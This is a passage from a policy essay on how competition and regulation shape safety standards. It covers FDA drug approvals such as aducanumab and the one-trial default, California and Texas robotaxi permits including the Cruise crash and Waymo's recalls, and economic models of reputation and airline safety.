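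HIV shows why patients wanted this. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the first protease inhibitors, 42 days after the company applied. The US death rate from HIV fell by almost half the next year as patients began taking combinations of these drugs. Many people would have died if the FDA had waited for a trial to measure the drugs' effect on deaths.

The record in cancer is weaker. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff, 2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that had won accelerated approval at least five years earlier. Confirmatory trials had shown a clinical benefit in only 20, yet the FDA had converted 29 to regular approval, sometimes based on another surrogate measure. Some trials were still running, so the lack of a demonstrated benefit doesn't prove that a drug is useless. But for several years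 patients were taking drugs that no trial had shown to help them live longer or feel better.

### Aducanumab

Biogen's antibody aducanumab removes amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Biogen ran two large trials and stopped both in March 2019, when an interim analysis predicted failure. After adding the remaining data, the company announced that one trial had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, a difference of 0.39 points on an 18-point scale. The other trial showed no benefit. If a drug has no effect, the chance that at least one of two trials succeeds is about 5%, twice the chance for a single trial.

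In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether the successful trial could serve as the main evidence that aducanumab worked. Ten said no, one was uncertain, and nobody said yes. On 7 June 2021, the day of its deadline, the FDA granted accelerated approval on a different basis, that the drug reduced amyloid. Three advisers resigned, including Aaron Kesselheim, a Harvard professor and co-author of two of the studies above. The written standard had not changed, but the FDA applied a much lower bar than its advisers had.

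*The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the staff of two House committees, found that the FDA had worked unusually closely with Biogen. The agency had considered traditional approval for nine months, then switched to the accelerated route after about three weeks of review. Biogen had a commercial interest in approval, but no rival was about to overtake it with a similar drug. Patients had no treatment that slowed Alzheimer's disease, and the Alzheimer's Association, the largest patient organisation, campaigned for approval.

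Insurers then demanded stronger evidence than the FDA had. Biogen initially charged $56,000 a year for the drug. In April 2022 Medicare, which insures most Americans over 65, decided to pay for it only within randomised trials. Some private insurers and large hospitals had already turned the drug down, and it earned about $3 million in 2021. Experts at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) recommended that Europe refuse it. The FDA had given Biogen until 2030 to report a confirmatory trial, but in January 2024 the company gave up both the trial and the drug.

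Later evidence has supported the FDA's reliance on amyloid more than its decision on aducanumab. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (Van Dyck et al., 2023) reported a trial of 1,795 patients in which a similar antibody slowed decline by 27% over 18 months. Removing amyloid can apparently help a little. It remains unknown whether aducanumab did so, because Biogen stopped the trial that might have answered the question. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

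### The one-trial default

The 1997 law let the FDA decide whether to accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, which can come from another drug in the same class, a related disease or research on how the drug acts. A company that wanted to run only one trial had to persuade the FDA that a second was unnecessary. In February 2026, Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, and Prasad announced that one trial would be the default. Reviewers who want a second trial would now have to justify it, as Arnold & Porter noted in its advisory.

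Prasad and Makary say that a trial costs $30 million to $150 million and may take years, so requiring one fewer would bring drugs to patients sooner and weaken an excuse for high prices. They also argue that the number of trials is a poor measure of evidence, because two trials that compare a new drug with an outdated treatment will both mislead doctors. Reviewers with only one trial to examine, they say, can make sure it uses the right comparison. The FDA would still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism were unclear or its benefit short-lived.

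The argument about quality is sound, but it is a stronger case for better trials than for fewer. It also depends on reviewers demanding more of the one remaining trial. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant quoted in BioSpace's *It’s Official* (2026), said he had worked on drugs that had a great first study and "didn't fare as well on the second". Under the new default, such a drug could go on sale without the second study that would have raised doubts.

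Other critics objected to how the decision was made. Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, told Al-Faruque that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation, and asked whether anyone from the FDA's drug centre had taken part. Richard Pazdur, who briefly ran that centre in late 2025, said the policy and how officials announced it were among his reasons for leaving. According to BioSpace, he was undecided about the policy when he was asked to approve a press release containing a quotation already written for him.

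The change was smaller than the announcement suggested, because the FDA had been accepting less evidence for decades. Darrow and colleagues found that the share of new drugs with at least two pivotal trials, the main trials behind an approval, fell from 81% in 1995–1997 to 53% in 2015–2017. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, reports that from 2017 approvals were most often supported by one study. More than half of the 49 new medicines approved in 2020 had a single pivotal trial, according to BioPharma Dive, and Arnold & Porter put the share for 2025 at roughly half. In *FDA’s prosaic single-trial default standard* (2026), BioCentury therefore doubted Makary's prediction of a surge in drug development.

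Although the number of trials fell, the median number of patients in a drug's pivotal trials was 774 in the earlier period and 816 in the later one, according to Darrow and colleagues' data. If companies replaced two small trials with one large one, they may have lost little protection against chance results, but they still lost the independent check of a second trial. Robert Califf, a former FDA commissioner, told Al-Faruque that many of the large heart-disease trials he had worked on essentially met the statistical standard of two trials.

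The FDA followed the article with stricter draft guidance in June 2026. A company with one trial will generally need either strong confirmatory evidence, usually from other well-controlled trials of related drugs or diseases, or a "highly persuasive" trial. A highly persuasive trial should measure an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death or irreversible harm, and its results should hold up across different groups of patients. The draft also warns that a well-run trial showing no effect can cast doubt on a successful one unless there is a compelling explanation, which would have been a problem for aducanumab.

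The draft is not binding, and the FDA took comments on it until 22 September, according to Goodwin's *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). By then Makary had resigned. In July his temporary successor, Kyle Diamantas, said that journal articles were not FDA policy, as reported in RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*. But he was discussing articles on other subjects, and the one-trial default is also in draft guidance. It is too early to see much of the new default's effect on approvals, because most drugs now under review entered trials under the old one.

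The FDA's leaders were not consistently lenient in this period, so the bar they applied became less predictable for companies as well as lower. Diana DeGette, a Democratic congresswoman, complained in a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that the agency had reversed itself and demanded a new trial of a gene therapy for Huntington's disease, although advocates and scientists considered such a trial unethical. In the days before the one-trial announcement, the agency had also refused to review a flu vaccine from Moderna and then reversed that decision.

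### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 Makary had announced another programme, which put pressure on reviews themselves. Each national priority voucher gave one drug a target review time of one to two months. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five priorities listed in FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*. Some, such as meeting large unmet medical needs, concern patients directly. Others, such as moving manufacturing to the United States or lowering prices, have no bearing on whether a drug is safe or works. BioCentury's *Makary’s priority pathway charts new territory, linking regulatory decisions to national security* noted that letting a political appointee help select the drugs also broke with precedent.

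The FDA says that these drugs must meet the same standards as any others, and that its usual centres make the final decision. Seven current or recent employees described the process differently to the Associated Press in January 2026. People familiar with the process said that a committee of senior officials, led by Prasad, voted on approvals, while the staff who had reviewed the data had no vote. The drug centre's director, George Tidmarsh, had declined to sign approvals because of doubts about whether the programme was legal. Sara Brenner, the FDA's second-in-command, then declined as well.

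The most detailed example is an obesity pill from Eli Lilly, which competes with Novo Nordisk for the same patients. Lilly wanted the FDA to finish its 60-day check for missing information in one week, and they settled on two weeks. One person involved said that key data on the drug's chemistry appeared to be missing, and that a senior official told reviewers they could overlook the regulations if the science was sound. The FDA later approved the pill. These accounts show a company pressing for less checking and getting much of what it asked for, but they come from anonymous staff who disliked the programme, and they don't show that the pill is unsafe.

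Kesselheim told the Associated Press that reviews of one to two months had no scientific precedent. Indinavir, which was reviewed in 42 days, is a counterexample, but it was a single drug for use in a fatal epidemic. The FDA first planned to award no more than five vouchers but had awarded 18 by January 2026, and a fifth of its drug centre's staff had left within a year. Officials were willing to exceed the review target, and delayed two voucher drugs partly over safety concerns that included a patient's death.

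The FDA eventually awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, according to McGovern's *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (2026). It has awarded none since Makary left in May. Reuters reported in November that the agency had shelved the programme and that career scientists were again setting the timelines for the nine drugs still in it, but the health department says the programme continues. On 30 November the department named Brenner acting FDA commissioner, as Gardner reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (2026).

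### Rivals, patients and politics

Drug companies will pay a great deal to overtake a rival. Congress rewards the developers of some drugs for neglected diseases with an older kind of voucher, which they can sell. It entitles the buyer to a six-month review of another drug but doesn't change the evidence required. In 2014 Regeneron and Sanofi bought one for $67.5 million and used it for a cholesterol drug. Amgen had already applied to sell a very similar drug, but the FDA approved Regeneron and Sanofi's in July 2015, about a month before Amgen's.

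Competition explains this demand for speed better than it explains the long decline in the number of trials. The FDA relaxed its requirements most for rare diseases and for cancers with few treatments, where patients had the strongest reason to accept uncertainty. Darrow and colleagues found that drugs for rare diseases rose from 18% of approvals in 1984–1995 to 41% in 2008–2018, so part of the decline reflects a different mix of drugs. If commercial pressure had been the main cause, standards should have fallen first in crowded markets. But the FDA raised them in 2008 for diabetes drugs, one of the most crowded markets, by requiring companies to rule out serious heart risks. Cancer fits this pattern less well, because some types have many competing drugs.

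The one-trial default could give rivalry a larger role because it covers common conditions. An analyst quoted by BioPharma Dive expected it to help companies working in psychiatry, immunology and cardiology. A second trial can add two to four years, according to Gibson Dunn's *One and Done*. When the FDA required two trials, running both did not put a company behind its rivals. If the agency accepts one, a company that voluntarily runs a second may reach the market years later. The law firm notes that insurers may be reluctant to cover drugs with only one trial, which would give companies some reason to run another.

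Politics explains the national priority vouchers better than competition does. The White House repeatedly announced drug companies' price cuts together with vouchers for those companies, and FDA staff had to hurry to vet vouchers for Lilly and Novo Nordisk in time for a presidential news conference. The awards stopped when Makary left, although competition between drug companies continued. Outside influence on a particular approval is much harder to prove, and RAPS's *Study highlights difficulty of measuring non-clinical factors* reports that researchers described measuring it as complex.

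Regulators could also weaken their standards to compete for the industry, but Europe has given the FDA little reason to do so. Downing and colleagues (2012), in *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics*, found that from 2001 to 2010 the FDA took a median of 322 days to review a new drug and the EMA took 366. Of the drugs that both approved, 64% were approved first in the United States, a reversal of the earlier "drug lag" behind Europe. FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) nevertheless presents its reforms as a way to keep the country the "global standard" for drug innovation. Concern about foreign competition makes more sense for early trials, which companies can easily run abroad, than for approvals, because only the FDA can approve drugs for the American market.

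Pitts asked whether regulators in Europe, Australia and Japan would now lower their own requirements. So far, foreign requirements could just as easily influence how drugs sold in America are tested. If regulators in a large foreign market still require two trials for a drug, a company that wants to sell it there will have to run the second trial anyway, although American patients may already be taking the drug when the results arrive.

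## Robotaxis: permits that can be suspended

Robotaxi companies do much of their testing on public streets, among people who have not agreed to take part, and some faults appear only once hundreds of cars are carrying passengers. California therefore lets companies onto its roads in stages and can suspend their permits at any stage. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that was competing with Alphabet's Waymo to cover San Francisco. Less than 14 months later, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis.

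### California's permit ladder

A company needs up to three permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The first allows testing with a trained employee in the driver's seat, and the second allows testing with nobody in that seat. The third, a deployment permit, allows the company to offer its service to the public. To charge fares, the company also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which sets different requirements for free pilot rides and paid ones (CPUC, 2026). The commission reviews the company's plan for keeping passengers safe, but leaves it mostly to the DMV to judge how well the car drives.

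When Cruise applied, getting a deployment permit depended largely on the company's own statements. Cruise certified that it had designed its cars to obey traffic laws, that they met industry standards against hacking, and that it had concluded from its own tests that they were safe. It also gave the DMV a summary of its testing, including the miles driven and the cause of every collision that injured someone or did more than $1,000 of damage. The rules set no minimum mileage or maximum crash rate.

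California's DMV adopted stricter rules in April 2026. Its *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company to submit a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that its system is safe, and the DMV may ask outside experts to review it. An ordinary car must also complete 50,000 test miles with a driver and another 50,000 without one. Before granting a permit, the DMV must find that the car does not pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, according to the law firm Covington (2026), so companies still have no crash rate to meet.

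Fifty thousand miles is enough to show whether a car keeps getting stuck, but it shows little about how often the car injures people. Waymo's researchers estimate that human drivers in the areas it serves have about 2.8 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.14 per 50,000. A car ten times as dangerous would average 1.4 and have about a one in four chance of finishing the 50,000 miles without an injury crash. Deaths are rarer still, and Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without one to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. No company could drive that far before launching, so much of the evidence has to come from cars already in service.

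### The race to cover San Francisco

In June 2022 Cruise became the first company allowed to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco, using up to 30 cars that could run only at night. GM had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030. In November 2023 the *New York Times* cited company insiders who said that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had put speed ahead of safety and wanted to dominate Waymo the way Uber had dominated Lyft. Insiders have reasons to blame the boss during a scandal, but their account fits the pace of Cruise's expansion, which included launches in Phoenix, Austin and Houston between December 2022 and October 2023.

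Both companies asked the utilities commission to let them charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. The city objected. In January 2023 its transportation authority described 911 calls about cars that drove erratically or blocked traffic, sometimes for hours, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). By August the fire department had counted 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with its work.

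The commission approved both companies' requests to expand on 10 August 2023, by three votes to one. John Reynolds, a former Cruise lawyer who voted for approval, said that the commission did "not yet have the data to judge AVs" against human drivers, but that he believed in AVs' potential to make roads safer.

Within days, Cruise cars had frozen at intersections and one had collided with a fire truck. The DMV's only formal options were to suspend or revoke Cruise's permits, which seemed drastic, so it persuaded the company to halve its fleet. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV had taken formal action against a self-driving company only twice. The first time was in 2021, after a car operated by Pony.ai hit a road divider and a sign.

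### The crash and what Cruise disclosed

The second was against Cruise. On the night of 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met with the DMV and federal officials the next day. It later insisted it had shown them the full video. The DMV said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, that it learned about the dragging from another government agency, and that it did not get the full video until 13 October. Cruise had also described the crash to reporters without mentioning the dragging.

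On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing, effective immediately. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four legal grounds. The two for deployment were that the cars' performance showed they were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The two for testing covered conduct that made testing an unreasonable risk to the public or required an immediate stop. Cruise kept its permit to test with a driver. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reported that the utilities commission then suspended Cruise's permission to carry passengers.

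Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise had hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees had known about the dragging before the meeting with the DMV. Cruise's representatives had tried to play the full video to officials, but a poor internet connection probably kept some of them from seeing all of it, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but found no proof that anyone had meant to deceive them. That last finding deserves some caution because Cruise was paying for the investigation, though the rest of the report was critical of the company.

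Three government bodies then penalised the company. Cruise agreed to pay the utilities commission $112,500. In September 2024 it agreed to pay the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) $1.5 million for leaving the dragging out of its crash reports. That November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and accepted a $500,000 fine.

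These penalties add up to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of the more than $10 billion GM had spent on Cruise. The suspension hurt Cruise far more. The company stopped driverless operations across the country two days later and recalled 950 cars. Vogt resigned in November, and in December it laid off about a quarter of its staff. Cruise never regained its driverless permits. When GM gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, it cited the time and money needed to expand, along with an increasingly competitive market.

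### An unsafe car and an incomplete account

The car's mistake and Cruise's silence were separate failures. The car could not detect that a person was underneath it. Exponent, an engineering firm that worked on the investigation, concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise corrected the car's mistake with new software in the recall.

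The failure to disclose was harder to fix because the DMV relied on companies to report what their cars had done. It had no inspectors at the scene and could see the car's recordings only if Cruise supplied them. The FAA was in a similar position when Boeing's engineers did not tell it what they knew about MCAS. All three penalties against Cruise were for what it had told officials or left out, not for how the car drove.

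No one can know whether full disclosure would have saved Cruise's permits. The DMV cited two separate grounds, that the cars were unsafe and that the company had been untruthful. But the crash began with a human driver's crime, Cruise had a software fix, and the DMV had responded to earlier incidents by negotiating. If Cruise had been candid, it would have had a good chance of keeping at least a reduced service.

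Competition explains Cruise's rapid expansion better than it explains either failure. A company under no competitive pressure could also have written software that misread such an unusual collision. According to Quinn Emanuel, Cruise's leaders were preoccupied after the crash with correcting news reports that wrongly blamed their car for the first impact. Cruise's ambitious plans and a rival in the same streets gave it more to lose from bad publicity, but the investigators did not describe anyone deciding to hide the dragging to stay ahead of Waymo.

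### Waymo's crash rates

Waymo expanded more slowly at first. When it received California's first driverless testing permit in 2018, it said it would start in a limited area and expand as it gained confidence and experience, according to Automotive Fleet. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but did not charge for driverless rides in San Francisco until after the August 2023 vote. It began driverless freeway trips for employees in January 2024, almost two years before offering them to the public.

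The best evidence about Waymo's safety comes from studies that compare its crashes with those of human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon et al., 2024) covered driverless trips in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles up to October 2023. Waymo's cars were in 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with an estimated 2.8 for human drivers, a reduction of about 80%. A follow-up study of 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury, but such crashes are so rare that the 95% confidence interval for the reduction ran from 39% to 99%.

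A third study used insurance claims, which don't depend on whether anyone called the police. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, while human drivers would have had about 26. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo now says it has 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries.

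Waymo's employees wrote both crash-rate studies, and they wrote the insurance study with Swiss Re, a reinsurance company. They published their methods, and federal rules require Waymo to report its crashes, so outsiders can check much of the work. The human crash rate is less certain because it comes mainly from police records, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to adjust for the missing ones. It also includes crashes involving drunk drivers and old cars without modern safety equipment, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat.

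A difference of around 80% is probably too large for these problems to explain, at least for injuries on city streets. The studies left out freeways, and they can't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people, because human drivers would have caused less than one death on average over 56.7 million miles.

### School buses, a blackout and closed freeways

A car can have a low crash rate and still drive dangerously. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past school buses that had stopped with red lights flashing, when children might have been crossing. Waymo issued a software recall in December 2025, and its recall filing listed no collisions. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the incidents reported to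 the agency happened after Waymo said the new software was fully in place, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

Large fleets can also cause problems that a small test fleet would not reveal. When a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. The California State Assembly paper says that emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and that one call was on hold for 53 minutes. Hundreds of stopped cars can block ambulances across a city, while a few are only a nuisance.

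The freeway service led to the most serious action against Waymo so far. Waymo opened it to the public in November 2025, and eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* presented the launch as a victory over Tesla and other rivals. In May 2026 Waymo paused the service after its cars drove into closed construction zones. It reported more than a dozen such cases to NHTSA, recalled its software and later resumed the service. On 5 November three Waymo cars entered another closure, on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day one tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280.

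The DMV barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, calling the service "an imminent hazard to public safety". It did so even though Waymo said the Route 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that earlier restrictions and fixes had not stopped the cars from entering work zones. Waymo then also paused freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the DMV has no authority, but kept operating on ordinary streets.

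Later that month, Waymo filed two more recalls covering its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles, one for closed freeway lanes and one for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Under California's rules, the state can immediately suspend cars whose driving software is under an open federal recall. Strictly applying that rule would have taken every Waymo off the state's roads and given companies a reason to avoid filing recalls. Restricting freeway driving addresses the closed-lane problem without punishing the company for admitting it.

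### Tesla's entry through Texas

Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in June 2025. Like Uber in 2016, it had chosen a state that required no special permit. Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025) describes about a dozen cars, each with an employee in the front seat to watch for mistakes. Within days, NHTSA was asking Tesla about apparent traffic violations. Texas had just passed a law that would require companies to obtain authorization, and Tesla launched before it took effect, although a group of Democratic legislators had asked the company to wait.

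The Texas requirement became enforceable on 28 May 2026. To get an authorization, a company must state in writing that its cars can obey traffic laws, record data, comply with federal law and stop safely if the system fails. It must also have insurance and give the state a plan for emergency workers. The Texas Department of Motor Vehicles' guide, *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program*, does not list test miles, crash data or a safety case among the requirements. The authorization is free and never expires. Under *S.B. No. 2807*, the department "shall approve" any complete application.

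The Texas Governor's Office reviewed the proposed rules because application requirements can keep companies out of a market and so "may affect competition". Texas still raised its written bar, from no permit to a light one, while companies were choosing where to expand. If states were competing only to attract the industry, one would expect no new requirement.

The larger difference from California is how quickly the state can act. The Texas department can suspend an authorization immediately if a company fails to update its paperwork. But if it finds a car unsafe, it must first send the company a notice with its evidence and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem. A restriction takes effect only if the company doesn't correct it, and after a chance for review. California can restrict a company immediately and hold a hearing afterwards, within 21 days of a request.

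Texas required so little that Tesla largely set its own deployment bar. Tesla expanded slowly and at first kept employees in the cars, although the state did not require them. *Tesla's Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (Insurance Journal, 2026) describes a limited service a year after the launch. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Austin fleet appeared to be driving without supervisors on board. Tesla was probably cautious more to avoid a public failure than because of any Texas rule.

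Evidence about the cars' safety is thin. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that Tesla filed four more crash reports with NHTSA by July, including one that involved a remote operator. Whether four crashes is many or few depends on the cars' mileage, which Texas does not require in its application.

Under California's stricter system, Tesla put an employee behind the wheel of every car when it launched its San Francisco Bay Area service in July 2025. It had a permit to test with a driver, but none for driverless testing or deployment. Waymo's service shows that a company could meet California's requirements by then, so Tesla's choice suggests either that the permits kept out a system that was not ready or that Tesla did not want to submit the required evidence.

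### Changes to the rules in California and Washington

California's April 2026 rules raised the bar in most respects. Besides requiring the safety case and test miles, they let the DMV limit the size of a company's fleet and where, when and in what weather it operates. A company with a permit must test for another 25,000 miles before making certain changes to its service. Emergency officials can order cars out of an area within two minutes, and companies must answer their calls within 30 seconds. Police can now report a driverless car's traffic violations to its manufacturer, which must pass the notice to the DMV, but the rules don't specify a fine for the notice.

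The DMV also gave way on some points. It had proposed a special permit for remote assistants, who advise cars that get stuck, but Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the final rules require one only for people who drive cars remotely. Companies also no longer have to report every disengagement, meaning each time a test driver or the car switches off the self-driving system for safety reasons. The California DMV acknowledged their complaints that these reports were burdensome and included routine events. The change was probably reasonable, because a company could reduce its disengagements by testing on easier roads, and the new reports cover hard braking, system failures and cars that get stranded in traffic.

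The federal government moved in the other direction. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and NHTSA does not approve them before they go on sale. The agency can exempt up to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer from standards that assume a human driver, such as those for mirrors. In June 2025 it promised to decide on exemptions in months instead of years. That August it gave Amazon's Zoox an exemption to demonstrate robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives in 2026, would raise the limit to 90,000.

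An exemption doesn't necessarily make a car less safe, because a robotaxi has no use for a driver's mirror. The changes to crash reporting are harder to defend this way. Since June 2025, companies have had five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report minor ones with less than $1,000 of damage. NHTSA also stopped requiring reports of many crashes involving driver-assistance systems if the only consequence was a towed vehicle. Fewer trivial reports could help investigators concentrate on serious crashes, but outsiders lose some of the data they need to compare companies.

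Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy justified the federal programme as part of a race with China. California has protected itself against further cuts to federal crash reporting. If NHTSA abolishes its reporting order, companies will still have to send the DMV the crash reports that the order required in June 2025.

### Did Cruise's fall raise the bar for its rivals?

Cruise's troubles clearly influenced California's rules. The California State Assembly paper points out that the DMV's new power to limit a fleet resembles the voluntary cut it had to negotiate with Cruise in August 2023. The emergency phone lines and exclusion zones come from a 2024 law that the legislature passed in response to complaints from San Francisco's public safety officials. When Waymo's cars drove into construction zones, the DMV could restrict Waymo's freeway service without having to negotiate a voluntary deal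 or shut the company down completely. A regulator is more likely to use its power to halt operations if it doesn't have to close a whole company each time.

There is much less evidence that Waymo's cars became safer because of what happened to Cruise. Their injury crash rate was already about 80% below the estimate for human drivers in the month of the suspension, and Waymo's recent claim of 82% is almost the same. The two figures cover different cities and use slightly different methods, but they don't suggest that Waymo had been neglecting safety and then stopped.

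Waymo did not become cautious about growth either. Its first recall, in February 2024, covered 444 vehicles, about a tenth the size of the fleet it recalled in November 2026. It had one fewer competitor for passengers and engineers, and it had California's driverless market almost to itself. Cruise's example may have encouraged Waymo to disclose problems quickly by showing how much concealment could hurt a company. But Waymo had been publishing detailed crash data since 2020 and already knew the value of doing so.

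Tesla began its service 20 months after Cruise's suspension. In California it kept drivers in its cars, as the permit system had required before the suspension. The Cruise case had little effect on Texas's power to intervene. If a robotaxi in Austin dragged a pedestrian, the department would still have to give the company notice and time to fix the fault before restricting the service.

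## Liability, insurance and shared reputation

Tesla was more cautious in Austin than Texas law required, probably because a public failure would have been expensive. Companies in many industries exceed the legal minimum for this reason. A company that sells a dangerous product can lose its customers, its insurance and a great deal of money in court, but that threat is enough to keep its safety bar high only under certain conditions.

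### What a good name is worth

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) worked out when a firm will keep a promise about quality that no court enforces. They assume that buyers can't check quality before they pay, that every buyer learns of any cheating by the next purchase and never trusts the firm again, and that managers care only about money.

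Suppose a safe heater costs $100 to make, skipping the safety checks saves $20, and the maker sells a million heaters a year. If competition pushes the price down to $100, the maker earns nothing by doing the checks and can earn $20 million by skipping them for a year, so it skips them. Buyers who foresee this won't pay $100, so nobody sells safe heaters even though people want them.

If buyers instead pay $103, the extra $3 brings in $3 million a year. All the future years of that income are worth $30 million today, which is more than the $20 million from cheating, so the maker keeps doing the checks. At $101 the future income would be worth only $10 million, and the maker would skip them. Honesty pays when

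premium / interest rate > saving from cutting quality,

so the premium here has to exceed $2. If the maker could double its sales during the year it cheated, the premium would have to exceed about $4.40.

Competition on price can therefore destroy the premium that makes honesty worthwhile. Klein and Leffler think this doesn't have to happen, because buyers who know roughly what quality costs will distrust very low prices. Firms then compete by spending on things like advertising, which they can't resell if they lose their customers.

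### When reputation is not enough

The heater maker's incentive to do the checks weakens quickly if the harm takes time to appear. If buyers learn about the skipped checks only after five years, the maker saves $20 million in each of those years, and the premium has to exceed about $12 for the checks to be worth doing. The premium also has to be higher if the harm is hard to trace. If there is only a one in four chance each year that buyers connect the accidents to the skipped checks, it has to exceed $8.

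A buyer may not be willing to pay anything extra for a heater that is less likely to burn down the neighbour's house. The maker's reputation with customers then does little to protect the neighbour, who needs a court that will make the maker pay for the damage.

But a court can't collect more than the company has. Suppose a company worth $500 million has a 1% chance of causing $5 billion of damage, and a $20 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution prevents $50 million of damage on average. But the owners can lose only $500 million, so it saves them $5 million on average. That is less than it costs, so they do better without it. In the testing game, a large enough loss L made thorough testing the best choice, but bankruptcy limits how large L can be.

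Compulsory insurance could solve this problem. An insurer that had to cover the full $5 billion would charge at least $50 million without the precaution and much less with it. This works only if the insurer can pay such a claim and can tell whether the company took the precaution. The MAX crisis at Boeing also showed that a loss deters managers only if they think it could happen.

### Airlines after 1978

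Until 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board controlled US airlines' fares and routes. Congress then let airlines compete on price, and many people feared that they would save money on maintenance and training. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* explains why the fear was reasonable. Passengers can't easily tell which of the mainstream airlines is safest, so an airline can't charge much more for being safer. An airline that spends less on safety saves money immediately and may not crash for years, by which time it may already be bankrupt.

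Yet flying continued to get safer. Rose (1991), in *Fear of Flying?*, found that accident rates after 1978 stayed close to the downward trend of 1955 to 1977. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with an equipment failure fell by 71% at the established airlines, compared with 54% for all accidents. One would expect the opposite if these airlines had skimped on maintenance. Lower fares also attracted people who would otherwise have driven, which is much more dangerous.

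New airlines are a possible exception. Their passengers had a 1 in 870,000 chance of dying on a flight, compared with 1 in 11.8 million at established airlines. But only 3 of the 19 new airlines had any passenger deaths, in one crash each, and most studies found that new airlines' total accident rates were no higher than established airlines'.

Congress had deregulated fares and routes, but the FAA still set standards for aircraft, pilots and maintenance. In 1978 it tightened the rules for small commuter airlines, whose passenger death rate then fell by more than half. The airline record is therefore good evidence that price competition need not lower safety when a regulator enforces a minimum, but we can infer little from it about what airlines would have done without that minimum.

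*Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) suggests that competition could still make companies less safe by reducing their profits. Using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986, Rose estimated that an increase of 7.6 percentage points in an airline's operating profit margin lowered its accident rate the following year by about 7%. The effect was larger when she compared each airline with itself over time, so it isn't just due to good managers improving both profits and safety.

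The link between profits and safety was clearest at the smaller airlines. A one-point rise in their margins was associated with 4% to 8% fewer reported safety incidents, while the largest airlines reported more incidents when profits were higher. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that these airlines can borrow more easily in bad years. If so, competition is most likely to reduce safety at small firms whose profits it lowers, and a regulator could concentrate its inspections on them.

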